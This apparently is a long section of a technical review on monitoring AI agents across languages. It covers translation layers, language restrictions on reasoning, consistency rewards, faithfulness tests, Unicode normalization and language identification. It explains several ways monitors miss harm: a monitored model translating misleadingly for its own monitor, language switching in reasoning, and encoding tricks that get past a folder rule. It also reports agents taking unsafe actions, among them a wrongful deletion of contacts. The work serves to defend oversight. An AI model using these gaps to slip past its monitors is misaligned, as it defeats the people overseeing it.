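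Translation caused a false alarm for one Arabic meme. Its caption, a complaint from a lovers' quarrel, literally translates as "You made me hate girls". Arabic speakers would take it as harmless exaggeration, something like "you've put me off dating", but the English version looks like hatred of women, and the model flagged it. Translation also caused misses, because Bengali captions often lost the marks of sarcasm, and Arabic dialect and local political references became neutral phrases.

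Native speakers rated samples of the translations on a four-point scale. For preserving meaning, translations into English averaged 2.89 from Spanish, 3.00 from Bengali, 3.75 from Arabic and 4.00 from German. F1 fell for German memes as well, so lost meaning can't fully explain the drops. One possible cause is that the models saw an English caption alongside a picture with German words in it. The German drop may also be partly due to chance, because the German collection has only 179 memes.

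Differences in the models and the material explain part of the conflict with the Meta results. Many of Meta's classifiers had little or no training on toxic text in the language they were judging, so even a flawed translation helped. The best of the meme models could already read all six languages, so translation could remove information but add little. An insult in a comment usually survives literal translation, whereas a meme may depend on tone, dialect and a shared joke. An agent's report that it has deleted some files is more like the comment, so translation should do it less damage, although none of these experiments used agents' working records.

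For each language, a developer can run the monitor on the same test items with and without translation, then translate only where detection improves. Wang and colleagues recommend combining small models trained on local material with large general ones, so that moderation never depends on a single translated version.

Developers can also translate the monitor's instructions, but the evidence for doing so is mixed. With instructions in Arabic instead of English, GPT-4o mini flagged 57% of harmless Arabic memes, up from 22%, while its miss rate fell only from 14% to 7%. The change barely affected Gemini 2.5 Flash. UbuntuGuard's results also gave developers little reason to translate a monitor's rules. In the meme study, however, adding one example of each label, chosen by native speakers, removed most of GPT-4o mini's extra false alarms.

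### Checking a translation without reading both sides

If a translator turns a Swahili threat into a polite English sentence, a reviewer who reads only English has no obvious way to notice. Researchers have tested several aids for people who can read either the original or the translation, but not both. In most of these experiments, participants could read only the original, whereas the reviewer can read only the translation.

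Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, showed 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish 20 sentences of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations. Half of the translations were good enough to share and half were not. Participants decided whether each one was safe to give to a neighbour, first without help and then with one of four aids:

- *Back-translation* turns the Spanish back into English, so that the reader can compare it with the original.
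- A *question-answer table* lists questions about the text, with one answer drawn from the original and another from the back-translation.
- An *explanation* is a language model's short written assessment of the translation.
- *Error highlights* mark the words in the Spanish that software considers wrong.

| Aid | Correct decisions with the aid | Cases in which the aid turned a correct decision into a wrong one |
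|---|---|---|
| Question-answer table | 76.5% | 7.8% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. Every aid except the highlights significantly improved participants' decisions compared with having no aid. Even with the best aid, people were wrong almost a quarter of the time, and with most aids they were better at recognising good translations than bad ones. For monitoring, recognising bad translations matters more, because accepting one may mean missing harm.

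In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked 65 doctors who knew no Chinese whether they would give patients Chinese translations of hospital discharge instructions. The randomised experiment compared back-translation with automatic quality estimates, which are scores from software that checks the translation against the original. Doctors who saw the quality estimates made better decisions overall, once the researchers had weighted each decision by the doctor's confidence, but doctors who saw back-translations caught more of the most dangerous errors.

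The estimates did poorly on those errors. Bilingual doctors judged that nine of the 28 translated sentences posed a moderate to life-threatening risk. The software rated two of the nine as consistent with the original and five as retaining most of the meaning. It gave the other two the lowest rating, including the single life-threatening case. A score for overall quality will hardly change when a translation gets the dose wrong but nearly every word right.

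Question-answer checks are meant to find the translation errors that matter. In *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), a language model extracts facts from the original, and another model writes questions about them and answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. Different answers suggest an error. When the researchers planted errors in translations, the overlap between the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.815 for misspellings and 0.496 for errors that changed the meaning.

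Both this method and the question-answer tables rely on back-translation, which can hide a mistake. Suppose a translation system misreads the Swahili clock and turns *saa nne asubuhi* (ten in the morning) into "four in the morning". If the same system translates the English back, it will probably produce *saa nne asubuhi* again, so the result will match the original even though the English is wrong. Back-translation can also introduce errors that the first translation didn't have. Mehandru and colleagues cite an earlier study in which back-translation made people more confident in translations without improving them.

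If a reviewer reads only English, back-translating the English translation produces a second Swahili text, and the reviewer can read neither. Ki and colleagues note that back-translation would not suit such reviewers and that researchers have yet to run the matching experiment with them. Quality estimates need no human reader, but the software has to be able to process the language, and it may do so no better than the monitor does. This is why UbuntuGuard's scores for its Ewe translations were doubtful.

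Having two unrelated systems translate the same message into English may suit the reviewer better. If one gives "ten in the morning" and the other "four in the morning", the monitor or an English-speaking reviewer can notice the disagreement and send the original to a Swahili speaker. None of these experiments tested that method, and it would fail whenever both systems made the same mistake. It would also double the cost of translation, so a developer might reserve it for messages that describe risky actions.

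### Letting the monitored model translate itself

The monitored model may be the best translator available. It often handles more languages than the monitor or a small translation system, and it has the context in which it wrote each message. A developer could have it produce an English version of every message instead of running a separate translator.

If the monitored model also translated for the monitor, the check would depend on the model being checked. The model could mislead the monitor intentionally or through an honest mistake. In the phone benchmark, for example, the ambiguous Japanese request led Claude to delete both of a user's American contacts. If Claude also translated that request for the monitor, it would probably write "delete my contacts from the US", and the deletion would look correct. A separate translator might choose the singular "contact", which would give the monitor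 a reason to flag the deletion of two.

A separate translator adds delay and, as Upadhayay and Behzadan point out, another place where the system can fail. But a small system trained only to translate is easier to trust than a capable agent, and its errors are less likely to match the agent's.

If no separate translator handles a language well, the developer can use a fresh session of the monitored model to translate, without showing it the task or what the agent did. That session would have no record of which contacts the agent had deleted, so it couldn't fit the translation to the action. It would still repeat any misreadings the model learned in training, so people who know the language would have to check a sample of its translations.

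## Experiments that restrict the language a model uses

A developer can also require the monitored model to reason or write only in languages the monitor reads well. This approach, called language restriction, avoids the need to retrain the monitor or add a translation layer, but it may make the monitored model less accurate or less useful to the people it serves.

How much such a restriction inconveniences users depends on which text the developer restricts. Suppose a colleague asks an office assistant in Swahili to delete last year's drafts, and the assistant produces reasoning text, a delete command and a reply. English reasoning doesn't inconvenience the colleague unless they want to read it, but an English reply is useless to someone who reads only Swahili. The command looks much the same in any language, although it may contain Swahili file names.

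### Why reasoning models mix languages

Many reasoning models switch languages partway through a problem when not restricted to one language. Researchers call this language mixing. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, studied it in QwQ-32B-Preview, a Chinese-English model from Alibaba, on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model mixed languages in 77.4% of its responses to Chinese versions of the problems and 0.6% of its responses to English versions. It switched about seven times per Chinese problem, mostly for a word or phrase, so about 4% of the text was in another language.

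Some of the switches look sensible. The model wrote the English word "undefined" in the middle of a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero. That word is shorter for the model to produce and less ambiguous than the Chinese alternatives. The model also used English for technical terms and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute". When it got stuck, it sometimes changed language altogether, usually without solving the problem.

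Li and colleagues trace language mixing to reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers. An earlier Alibaba model without this training mixed languages in 8.8% of Chinese problems. In a separate training run on another model, mixing increased during training, and mixed-language responses scored better than the rest. *x1* (2026) reports a similar but very small association on two multilingual mathematics tests and suggests that developers might use mixing as a signal when designing rewards. That would be bad for a monitor that reads only one of the languages.

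Language mixing also complicates the idea in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that a monitor should flag unexpected switches. With QwQ-32B-Preview, a rule that flagged every switch would have flagged three-quarters of the Chinese problems, so a developer would have to make switching rare before using such a rule.

### Instructions and opening sentences

The simplest restriction is an instruction to think in a given language, but models often don't follow it. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested six open models on XReasoning, a benchmark they built from 370 mathematics and science questions in 11 languages. Given a plain instruction, a 32-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in the requested language on 46% of competition mathematics questions. When asked to use French, it almost always reasoned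 in English.

A stronger method is to write the beginning of the reasoning for the model. The researchers inserted a statement, in the requested language, that the model would now think in that language, and the model continued from there. Use of the requested language rose from 46% to 98%, and accuracy fell from 26% to 17%. The pattern was similar across the six models. On the harder questions, use of the requested language typically rose from below 50% to around 90% or more. Training a smaller model on just 100 examples in each of several languages also increased its use of the requested language and lowered its accuracy.

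The effect on accuracy varies with the task and the language. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used the same method on multiple-choice questions of general knowledge. With the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the share of reasoning in French rose from 5% to 97%, and accuracy rose from 73% to 75%. But when they made Alibaba's Qwen3 14B reason in Swahili instead of its usual English, accuracy fell from 48% to 24%. Forcing a language seems to reduce accuracy most when the problem needs long reasoning or the model is weak in that language.

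Models can also stop following a language instruction as tasks get harder. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) gave models mathematics problems at four difficulty levels in eight languages and told them to reason and answer in the language of the question. On the easiest Bengali problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reasoned in Bengali 98% of the time. At the next level it did so less than 2% of the time, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 47.5% to 50.9%. In Swahili, accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.7% as the model stopped using Swahili. The model was apparently more accurate on the harder problems because it had switched to a language it handles better.

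A developer who checks compliance only on easy tasks could therefore be badly misled. The developer also needs to repeat the check after compressing a model to make it cheaper to run. In the same study, one compression method lowered average compliance by 5.4 points in the DeepSeek model and raised it by 4.3 points in another.

### Blocking words from other languages

A more direct method restricts the model's language as it generates text. A language model writes in short pieces called tokens, choosing each one from a long list of candidates. A developer who controls this step can remove every candidate that belongs to an unapproved language.

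Li and colleagues made QwQ-32B-Preview write only Chinese, apart from mathematical notation. Accuracy on the Chinese version of MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, but the Chinese-only model did better than the unrestricted one on fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance examination. Such problems appear mostly in Chinese in the training data, which probably explains why switching to English lowered accuracy on them. The researchers also trained a small classifier to predict whether each possible switch would help, and using it to guide the model raised accuracy by 2.92 points.

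Chinese and English are an easy pair for this method because they use different characters. Blocking one language without damaging the other would be much harder with Swahili and English, which share an alphabet, because a short token such as "ni" could belong to either. The method also requires control over how the model generates text, which customers of a closed model rarely have.

### Rewards for staying in one language

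Training can make a model prefer the approved language without blocking anything. The usual tool is a language consistency reward, which a developer adds to the reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, describe a common version. For each question, the model makes several attempts. A program scores each attempt, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. The strength of the push is

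push = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The design of the reward determines whether using the required language or answering correctly takes priority. A soft reward might give 1 point for a correct answer and another 0.1 for using the right language. Zhang and colleagues use a strict rule that scores an attempt −1 if a language detector finds any language other than the required one in the reasoning or the answer. Otherwise, the attempt scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The example below omits a bonus they give to correct attempts whose reasoning resembles the model's own English reasoning. Suppose the required language is English and the model makes four attempts.

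| Attempt | Soft reward | Push | Strict reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in English | 1.1 | +1.09 | 1 | +1.51 |
| Wrong, in English | 0.1 | −0.90 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Correct, in Swahili | 1.0 | +0.90 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, in Swahili | 0 | −1.09 | −1 | −0.90 |

The soft reward still encourages a correct answer in Swahili. The strict reward discourages that answer and slightly encourages a wrong answer in English, which helps the monitor but could make the model less accurate. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained with the strict reward kept to the language of the question almost 100% of the time.

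Researchers disagree about how much rewarding language consistency reduces accuracy. According to *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), earlier work on a small model found that rewarding only accuracy drove language consistency to zero, and that adding a consistency reward restored it without reducing accuracy. Zhang and colleagues cite another study in which restoring consistency caused a large drop in accuracy. DeepSeek's developers also saw accuracy fall when they added such a reward to R1's training. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) cites a project that moved a model's reasoning into German, French, Italian and Spanish with little loss of accuracy.

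*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on models of the same size. The table shows the results for Qwen3 8B, averaged over French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. The first three rows use the model as Alibaba released it, and the last three use versions the researchers trained, so the two groups aren't directly comparable.

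| Method | Reasoning steps in the question's language, easier test | Accuracy, easier test | Accuracy, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, no restriction | 20% | 45% | 24% |
| Released model, instruction | 25% | 65% | 25% |
| Released model, first word written for it | 96% | 37% | 25% |
| Trained for correct answers only | 21% | 81% | 40% |
| Trained with a soft language reward | 98% | 77% | 32% |
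| Trained with a gradually rising language target | 99% | 79% | 38% |

The soft reward lowered accuracy by four points on the easier test and eight on the harder one. Most of that loss disappeared when Wang, Liu and colleagues introduced the new language gradually. They first trained the model on English reasoning with 30% of the lines translated. Then they gave a small bonus for correct answers with at least 10% of the steps in the question's language, and raised that minimum in stages to 95%. The instruction hardly changed the reasoning language, so the accompanying jump in accuracy on the easier test probably has some other cause.

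Because a program has to judge the language of every attempt, a coarse language detector can end up rewarding poor compliance.

Developers can also reward the language of answers alone. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) gives each answer up to 1.5 points for matching the meaning of a reference answer and 1 point for not mixing languages. The paper calls this language reward a hard constraint, but a mixed-language answer with a similarity of 0.9 would earn 1.35 points, while a single-language answer with a similarity of 0.2 would earn only 1.3. To make it a real constraint, a developer would have to give mixed-language answers no points or a penalty.

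### Restricting a model to English

Most of these experiments push models away from English, because the researchers want people to be able to read the reasoning in their own language. Monitoring usually requires pushing models toward English, which is often the language the monitor reads best. Most models also reason best in English, so the accuracy losses above are poor estimates of how restricting a model to English would affect its accuracy.

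Barua, Eisape and colleagues provide a better estimate in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025). They gave models questions in nine languages and had them reason in either English or the question's language. The table shows the accuracy on MATH500 of one model based on Qwen3 8B. It scored 94.6% when the questions and reasoning were both in English.

| Language of the question | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in the question's language |
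|---|---|---|
| French | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| Japanese | 93.2% | 77.6% |
| Latvian | 93.6% | 70.0% |
| Telugu | 90.2% | 30.0% |
| Swahili | 71.4% | 21.2% |
| Average of all nine | 90.4% | 62.0% |

The comparison somewhat favours English, because the researchers had just trained the model on 20,000 examples of English reasoning. But they also tested DeepSeek models, which they hadn't trained. Reasoning in the question's language instead of English cut the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter version by 28.8% on average. In all nine languages, it did no better than a 7-billion-parameter version reasoning in English.

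Models also follow instructions to reason in English more readily than instructions to use other languages. In XReasoning, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that ignored requests for French reasoned in English every time it was asked to for questions in ten of the 11 languages, and 93% of the time for questions in Chinese. An English restriction would often require only what the model already does. Some researchers train models to reason in English. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) describes a method called TAPO, which has a model translate each question into English before reasoning and rewards it for translating well.

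One exception was the Chinese examination problems, which models solved better when reasoning in Chinese. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) also notes cases in which reasoning in the question's language works better than reasoning in English. Reasoning in English also doesn't help when a model misreads the question, which is probably why the score for Swahili questions stayed 23 points below the score for English ones. A model that leaves the approved language may not switch to English. When Qi and colleagues asked the DeepSeek model to reason in Japanese, it mostly reasoned in Chinese, so a monitor for such a model should be able to read Chinese as well.

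Qi and colleagues also object that users may not be able to use a model's reasoning for oversight if they can't read the language it is in. If the model reasons in English, a Swahili speaker who can't read English loses the chance to spot a mistake in the assistant's plan. A developer could give the user a translation and have the monitor read the original English.

None of these experiments had a monitor look for harm in the restricted text, but the invented detection rates from the theory (95% in English and 20% in Swahili) can illustrate the possible benefit. If the assistant reasons in English on 98% of Swahili requests, a monitor that reads the reasoning would detect 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 93.5% of the harm, as long as harm is no more common in the other 2%. The assured rate would still be 20%, because all the harm could be in that 2%. The developer can raise it by holding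 any task in which the reasoning is not all in English and sending it to a person who reads the language. If that person catches 90% of what the monitor missed, the assured rate rises to 92%. All of this depends on recognising the language correctly.

### Reasoning in English and answering in the user's language

A natural compromise is to keep the reasoning in English and translate only the answer, which would let the monitor read the reasoning and the user read the reply. The experiments support keeping the reasoning in English better than they support translating the answer.

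Zhao, Liu and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer questions using reasoning it had written for the same questions in another language. The model answered 26% of Swahili grade-school mathematics questions correctly with its Swahili reasoning and 85% with the reasoning it had written for the English versions. A model can therefore use English reasoning to answer a Swahili question, at least when the reasoning was written for an English version of the question and the answer is a number.

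Writing the answer in the right language is a separate skill. Barua and colleagues did not test it, because they had the models answer in English whenever they reasoned in English. Shafique and Marchisio tested it by letting two smaller models reason in any language but telling them to answer in the language of the question. On the hardest problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered in the right language less than 90% of the time in six of the eight languages, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning did so in seven. The larger Qwen3 30B was told to reason in the language of the question as well. It never did so in Arabic, but it answered in the right language at least 90% of the time in all eight languages. The compromise looks feasible for capable models but unreliable for small ones.

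A developer can instead split the work into separate steps, as *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026) does. The first step translates the question into English, the second produces reasoning and an answer in English, and the third translates the answer back. In the basic version, the third step receives only the English answer. A fuller version also gives it the original question and the English reasoning, and prompts for an answer that suits the user's culture.

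The fuller version is probably better for the user, but it makes monitoring harder. In the basic version, the monitor can approve the English answer, and the last step only has to translate it faithfully. In the fuller version, the last step produces partly new text in Swahili, so the developer can't rely on that approval alone and would need to check the final text too.

A model that reasons in English can lose details from a source text in another language. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a study of models that answer from German documents, gives the example of a model that wrote the name "Südask" as "Sudask" when it reasoned in English but kept the umlaut when it reasoned in German. The slip is trivial in an essay, but an agent that drops an accent might open the wrong file or email the wrong person.

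However, English reasoning can show a monitor how the model interpreted a request. If Claude had written "the user wants to delete both" before deleting the two American contacts in the phone benchmark, an English-reading monitor could have detected the assumption and paused the deletion.

### Do actions depend less on language?

An agent's actions usually have a fixed format, such as a command or a call to a named tool. *MAPS*, a benchmark by Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025), offers indirect evidence that structured work is less sensitive to language. The researchers translated 805 agent tasks into 11 languages and left the agents' tools and documents in English. On everyday assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web, the success rate fell from 47.4% in English to an average of 35.8% in the other languages. It fell by 0.1% on mathematics and 1.3% on software repair. The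 pattern was similar when the researchers ran every agent on one model, GPT-5-mini.

The likely reason is that the mathematics and software tasks contained little translated text for the agent to misread, because equations and code were left unchanged. One agent lost 12% of its accuracy on the assistant tasks when they weren't in English, but almost none on the mathematics tasks. These results measure how well agents do the tasks, so they don't directly show that a monitor would judge structured actions more accurately.

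In the *MAPS* security tests, agents took unsafe actions in 32.7% of English cases and 47.3% of cases in other languages. Translating the input into English first reduced the non-English rate to 40.4%, and it recovered about half of the performance lost outside English on the assistant tasks. For a monitor that works best in English, the average detection rate could therefore overstate how much of these agents' harm it catches.

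The format of an action may stay fixed while the choice of actions changes. Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, gave eight models the same tasks in up to 41 languages, with a small set of tools for jobs such as translating, searching and calculating. They compared the sequence of tools that a model chose in two languages with the sequences it chose in two runs in the same language:

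retention = similarity between languages / similarity within one language

Four large models each had a retention of 71–73% when the researchers made them always choose the most probable next token. For Llama 4 Maverick, similarity was about 0.90 within a language and 0.64 between languages. These figures are inflated because sequences from unrelated tasks were more than half alike by chance. Correcting for chance cut retention to roughly a fifth of its original level.

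A monitor that has learned what normal work looks like from English sessions could therefore misjudge Hindi ones, even if it can read every tool name. Many non-English sessions began with a translation into English. When the researchers required this as the first step, the two models that had previously done it least became more consistent between languages on five of six benchmarks, while the model that had done it most became more consistent on only two.

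The models also planned in English without being told to. For prompts in scripts such as Devanagari, about 99% of their reasoning text was in basic Latin characters. The researchers told two models to reason in the language of the task, but these models used a non-Latin script in less than 1% of the sessions where the task called for one. This is encouraging for a monitor that reads English, although the study used simulated tools and the agents never saw the results of their actions.

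A fixed format helps only if the agent follows it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b produced no readable action in 76.4% of sessions because it described its tool choice in ordinary prose. Two worked examples in the prompt raised its measured accuracy 26-fold. A monitor that looked only for correctly formatted actions would have found none in most of the original sessions, so it should treat an unreadable action as a reason to stop the agent.

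Actions can also contain free text. The command to send an email is the same in every language, but any harm is likely to be in the message. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) studies a common fault in which a model calls the right tool but fills in the details in a language other than the user's. It proposes training rewards that penalise the mismatch, since a tool may need a search term or an address in the user's language. Forcing all such text into English would break the tool for those users. It is more practical to keep tool names and settings in a fixed format and translate any free text for the monitor to check.

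### Readable reasoning can leave out what drove the answer

Restricting a model to English makes its reasoning easier to read, but monitoring also requires the reasoning to reflect how the model reached its answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested faithfulness in 11 languages by changing a number in the last sentence of a model's reasoning and asking for the final answer. If the model relies on what it wrote, the wrong number should appear in the answer.

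With the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the wrong number appeared in the answer 12% of the time in English and 40–61% of the time in the other ten languages. When the researchers instead removed the last third of the reasoning, a 70-billion-parameter model lost 22 points of accuracy in English and 36 in German. The written reasoning often affected the answer least in English, the language a developer would most like to require. However, the larger model followed the wrong number in 24% of English cases and only 7% of Chinese ones, and two Qwen3 models mostly ignored it in every language.

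A model that ignores a planted mistake may have noticed that the last line contradicted the earlier ones, worked out the answer internally or remembered it from training, so ignoring the mistake doesn't mean that the model is hiding anything. The researchers suspect that the Qwen3 models had already seen the test questions. Larger models generally depended less on the end of their reasoning and more on the earlier steps, so a monitor that reads only the conclusion would miss more with a larger model. The tests cover only arithmetic, and the results could be different when a model reasons about something like whether to delete a file.

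Still, restricting a model to English can't add evidence that its reasoning never contained. A developer can run a similar test on an agent in a safe copy of its working environment by changing a step in its plan and checking whether its actions change. If they don't, the monitor should rely more on the agent's commands and on records of what those commands did.

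## Engineering practice for normalizing text and identifying its language

Translation layers and language restrictions both rely on software that identifies a text's language. That software works best when text is encoded consistently, because text that looks identical on a screen can be stored differently. Engineers have good tools for making encoding consistent, but language identification is less reliable, especially for low-resource languages, in which monitors also tend to do badly.

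### One letter, two encodings

Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses for text, gives each character a number called a code point. NLP Citations' *Unicode Normalisation* gives the example of "é", which can validly be encoded either as a single code point or as the code point for "e" followed by one for the accent. Both look the same to a reader, but a program that compares them finds no match.

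Suppose a company forbids its office assistant to change a folder called "Café", and the rule stores the "é" as one code point. If the assistant writes the letter as two code points, a simple check won't match the two names and will allow the change.

Normalization prevents this by converting different encodings of the same text to one standard form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent characters, such as the two versions of "é", should always look and behave the same. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters that may differ in appearance or use, such as 5 and the superscript ⁵. The four standard forms treat "é" and "10⁵" as follows.

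| Form | Code points in "é" | "10⁵" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| NFD | Two | 10⁵ |
| NFC | One | 10⁵ |
| NFKD | Two | 105 |
| NFKC | One | 105 |

A program produces any of these forms by splitting characters into their parts and putting accents in a fixed order. For the two forms ending in C, it then recombines the parts where it can. The two forms with a K also remove compatibility differences, which is useful for searching but can change the meaning. If an assistant reports that it has deleted 10⁵ files, the NFKC version of its report will say 105 instead of 100,000. The Unicode Consortium warns developers not to apply the K forms blindly to arbitrary text.

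NFC is the better default for text that a monitor reads. It keeps these distinctions, and conversion is quick because much text is already in NFC. Developers should normalize a message after assembling it, since joining two normalized pieces can produce text that isn't normalized, such as when the second piece starts with a combining accent.

Normalization doesn't enable a monitor to read a new language. For example, the Swahili report *Nimefuta faili za zamani kama ulivyoomba* contains only unaccented Latin letters, which all four Unicode normalization forms leave unchanged.

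### Standardize, check, then act

MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes programs that check input before converting it to standard form. The conversion can then turn text that passed the check into text that would have failed it, so programs should decode and convert input before checking it. MITRE also tells developers not to decode the same input twice, because the second decoding could change text that the program has already checked.

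A monitored system must also act on the same form of the text that the monitor read. Suppose the system normalizes a copy of each command for the monitor but runs the original. On a disk that treats the two encodings of "Café" as different names, two folders could look identical, and the monitor might approve the deletion of one while the system deletes the other. To avoid this, the system can store the normalized command and run that version. The command will sometimes fail because the only folder on the disk uses the other encoding, but a failed deletion is much easier to fix than a wrong one.

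A translation layer can't fully meet this requirement. The monitor reads English while the user receives Swahili, and the two may not be equivalent. But if the developer translates only the prose, the monitor still sees the exact commands and file names that the system will use.

### How software recognises a language

Most language identifiers rely on short runs of characters, called n-grams. The Swahili word *nimefuta* contains the three-letter runs "nim", "ime", "mef", "efu", "fut" and "uta". Such runs occur at different rates in Swahili and English, so a program can learn the rates from labelled text and pick the language that best fits a new text.

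Many current identifiers use fastText. It represents each word and n-gram as a list of numbers, adds the lists together and feeds the total to a simple classifier (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026, *OpenLID-v3*). Two widely used examples are OpenLID, which covers about 200 languages, and GlotLID, which covers about 2,000. Mukherjee and colleagues used GlotLID to check the languages that models listed. Lingua, a smaller library for 75 languages, first rules out languages by their alphabet and any distinctive letters, then compares runs of one to five characters (docs.rs, *lingua 1.8.0*).

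Adding a language to an identifier can take fairly little training. In *What Language is This?*, Meister, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) built an identifier that learns a separate set of word-piece frequencies for each language, so a developer can add a language without retraining the rest. It was right 69% of the time after training on five examples per language and 89% with 25.

An identifier also needs some assumption about how common each language is. Probability theory combines this with the evidence from the text:

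score for a language = P(text | language) × P(language)

Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?*, give an example in which 40% of all text is English and one text in a million is in a rare language. If a message fits the rare language 100 times better than it fits English, English is still 4,000 times more likely. They argue that software should use local information instead, such as the user's settings or the earlier conversation. If the message comes from a colleague who writes half of their messages in the rare language, it is 99% likely to be in that language.

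Dent and colleagues describe a strict version of this idea, which rules out unlikely languages, and a softer one, which leaves them a small probability. A monitor needs the softer version, because if the agent unexpectedly switches to a language the identifier has ruled out, the identifier will mislabel the text.

The same thing happens with languages an identifier never learned. Dent and colleagues entered a Louisiana Creole sentence meaning "I just made this example to show why it does not work" into Google Translate, which identified it as Bambara, a West African language, and produced "I'm sure I did example to show coffee li marsh pa". Fedorova and colleagues report that an earlier version of OpenLID put so much unrecognised material from a large collection of web text under Ligurian, a language of north-western Italy, that they call it a "trash bin" language. They added a label for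 text that isn't in any language, such as computer code, and rejected labels with a confidence below 0.5. Both measures would help with an agent's working record, which is full of code.

### Accuracy on ordinary text

Language identifiers do very well on clean, carefully edited sentences. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had volunteers, mostly native speakers, label 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages, then tested eight identifiers on these lines and on older collections. The table shows GlotLID's F1, averaged with equal weight for each language GlotLID covers.

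| Type of text | Languages | GlotLID's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Professionally translated sentences (FLORES+) | 204 | 96.5 |
| Bible verses | 927 | 93.0 |
| Social media posts | 62 | 85.8 |
| Web pages (*CommonLID*) | 96 | 68.6 |

Most of the other identifiers scored between 58 and 73 on the web pages, although CLD2, an older Google tool, reached 79 on the 68 languages it covers. The researchers used existing identifiers to help choose the web pages and removed lines of fewer than ten characters, so the language of random web text could be even harder to identify.

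However, an average that gives every language equal weight can make an identifier look worse than it is on typical text. *MixLID* (Hong, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of GlotLID on 58 of the *CommonLID* languages. It labelled 94.6% of lines correctly, but its average F1 was 83.5, because errors lower F1 more for languages with few lines.

**Low-resource languages.** *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) grouped languages by how much data exists for them. On children's stories, GlotLID's F1 was 97 for the best-resourced group and 62.5 for the least-resourced. On professional translations, it was 55 for the least-resourced group. Part of the problem is that GlotLID doesn't support some of the languages, and leaving those out raised the average for the translations from 65 to 87. Another part is the training text, which for many low-resource languages comes from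 a single source such as the Bible (*ConLID*; Foroutan, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2025). An identifier trained on a language only through scripture may not recognise it in a report about deleted files. *ConLID*'s training method raised performance on unfamiliar kinds of text by 3.2 points in low-resource languages.

Large language models are not a reliable substitute for a dedicated language identifier. On 76 widely supported languages, GPT-5 had an F1 score of 91.8, close to GlotLID's 93.5, but on African languages it scored 66.6 against GlotLID's 90.6. If a developer used the monitor itself to check whether it can read a message, the check would be least reliable in the languages the monitor handles worst, where it is most needed.

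**Short texts.** Lingua correctly identified 73.9% of single German words, 94.1% of word pairs and 99.7% of full sentences. *Language Identification via Compositional Data Analysis* (2026) reports the same pattern in a small test with six languages, where errors were concentrated in texts of under 50 characters. Some words belong to several languages. *Are you speaking my languages?* (2026) cites "ja", which exists in more than ten, and suggests using the user's profile or the conversation to decide. It also suggests that checking for an unexpected script can be more practical than identifying the language. This check would quickly reveal Hindi in a record that should be in English, but it would miss Swahili, which uses the same alphabet as English.

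**Mixed text.** Most identifiers give one label to a whole text. Ojo and colleagues tested whether the top two guesses of several identifiers named both languages in mixed sentences. The best result was 16%, for OpenLID on Basque and Spanish, and most were near zero. Hong and colleagues did much better with MixLID, which labels each word. They trained it first on single-language text and then on real and artificial mixtures. It labelled 93.2% of words correctly on average across 11 language pairs, compared with 71.6% for the best earlier tool. The training data included material from the same collection as this test, but accuracy was just as high on three pairs from a different collection. None of the tested pairs included an African language. A tool like this could have found the scattered English words in QwQ-32B-Preview's Chinese reasoning, which a single label for the whole text would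 miss.

**Closely related languages.** The sentence *Je to obrovský problém* ("It is a huge problem") is correct in both Czech and Slovak. *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) collected 655 such sentences, and OpenLID labelled 91% of them as Czech. Among sentences valid in both Portuguese and Galician, GlotLID labelled 97% as Portuguese. *AfroScope* (2026) lists 30 African languages in 13 groups whose members are commonly confused with one another.

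These confusions matter less for a monitor than the figures suggest. If the monitor reads both Czech and Slovak well, the wrong label changes nothing. Dent and colleagues similarly treat identification in general as a way of routing text, which developers should judge by what happens afterwards. The dangerous confusions are between a language the monitor reads and a related one it doesn't, and a developer should test those pairs separately.

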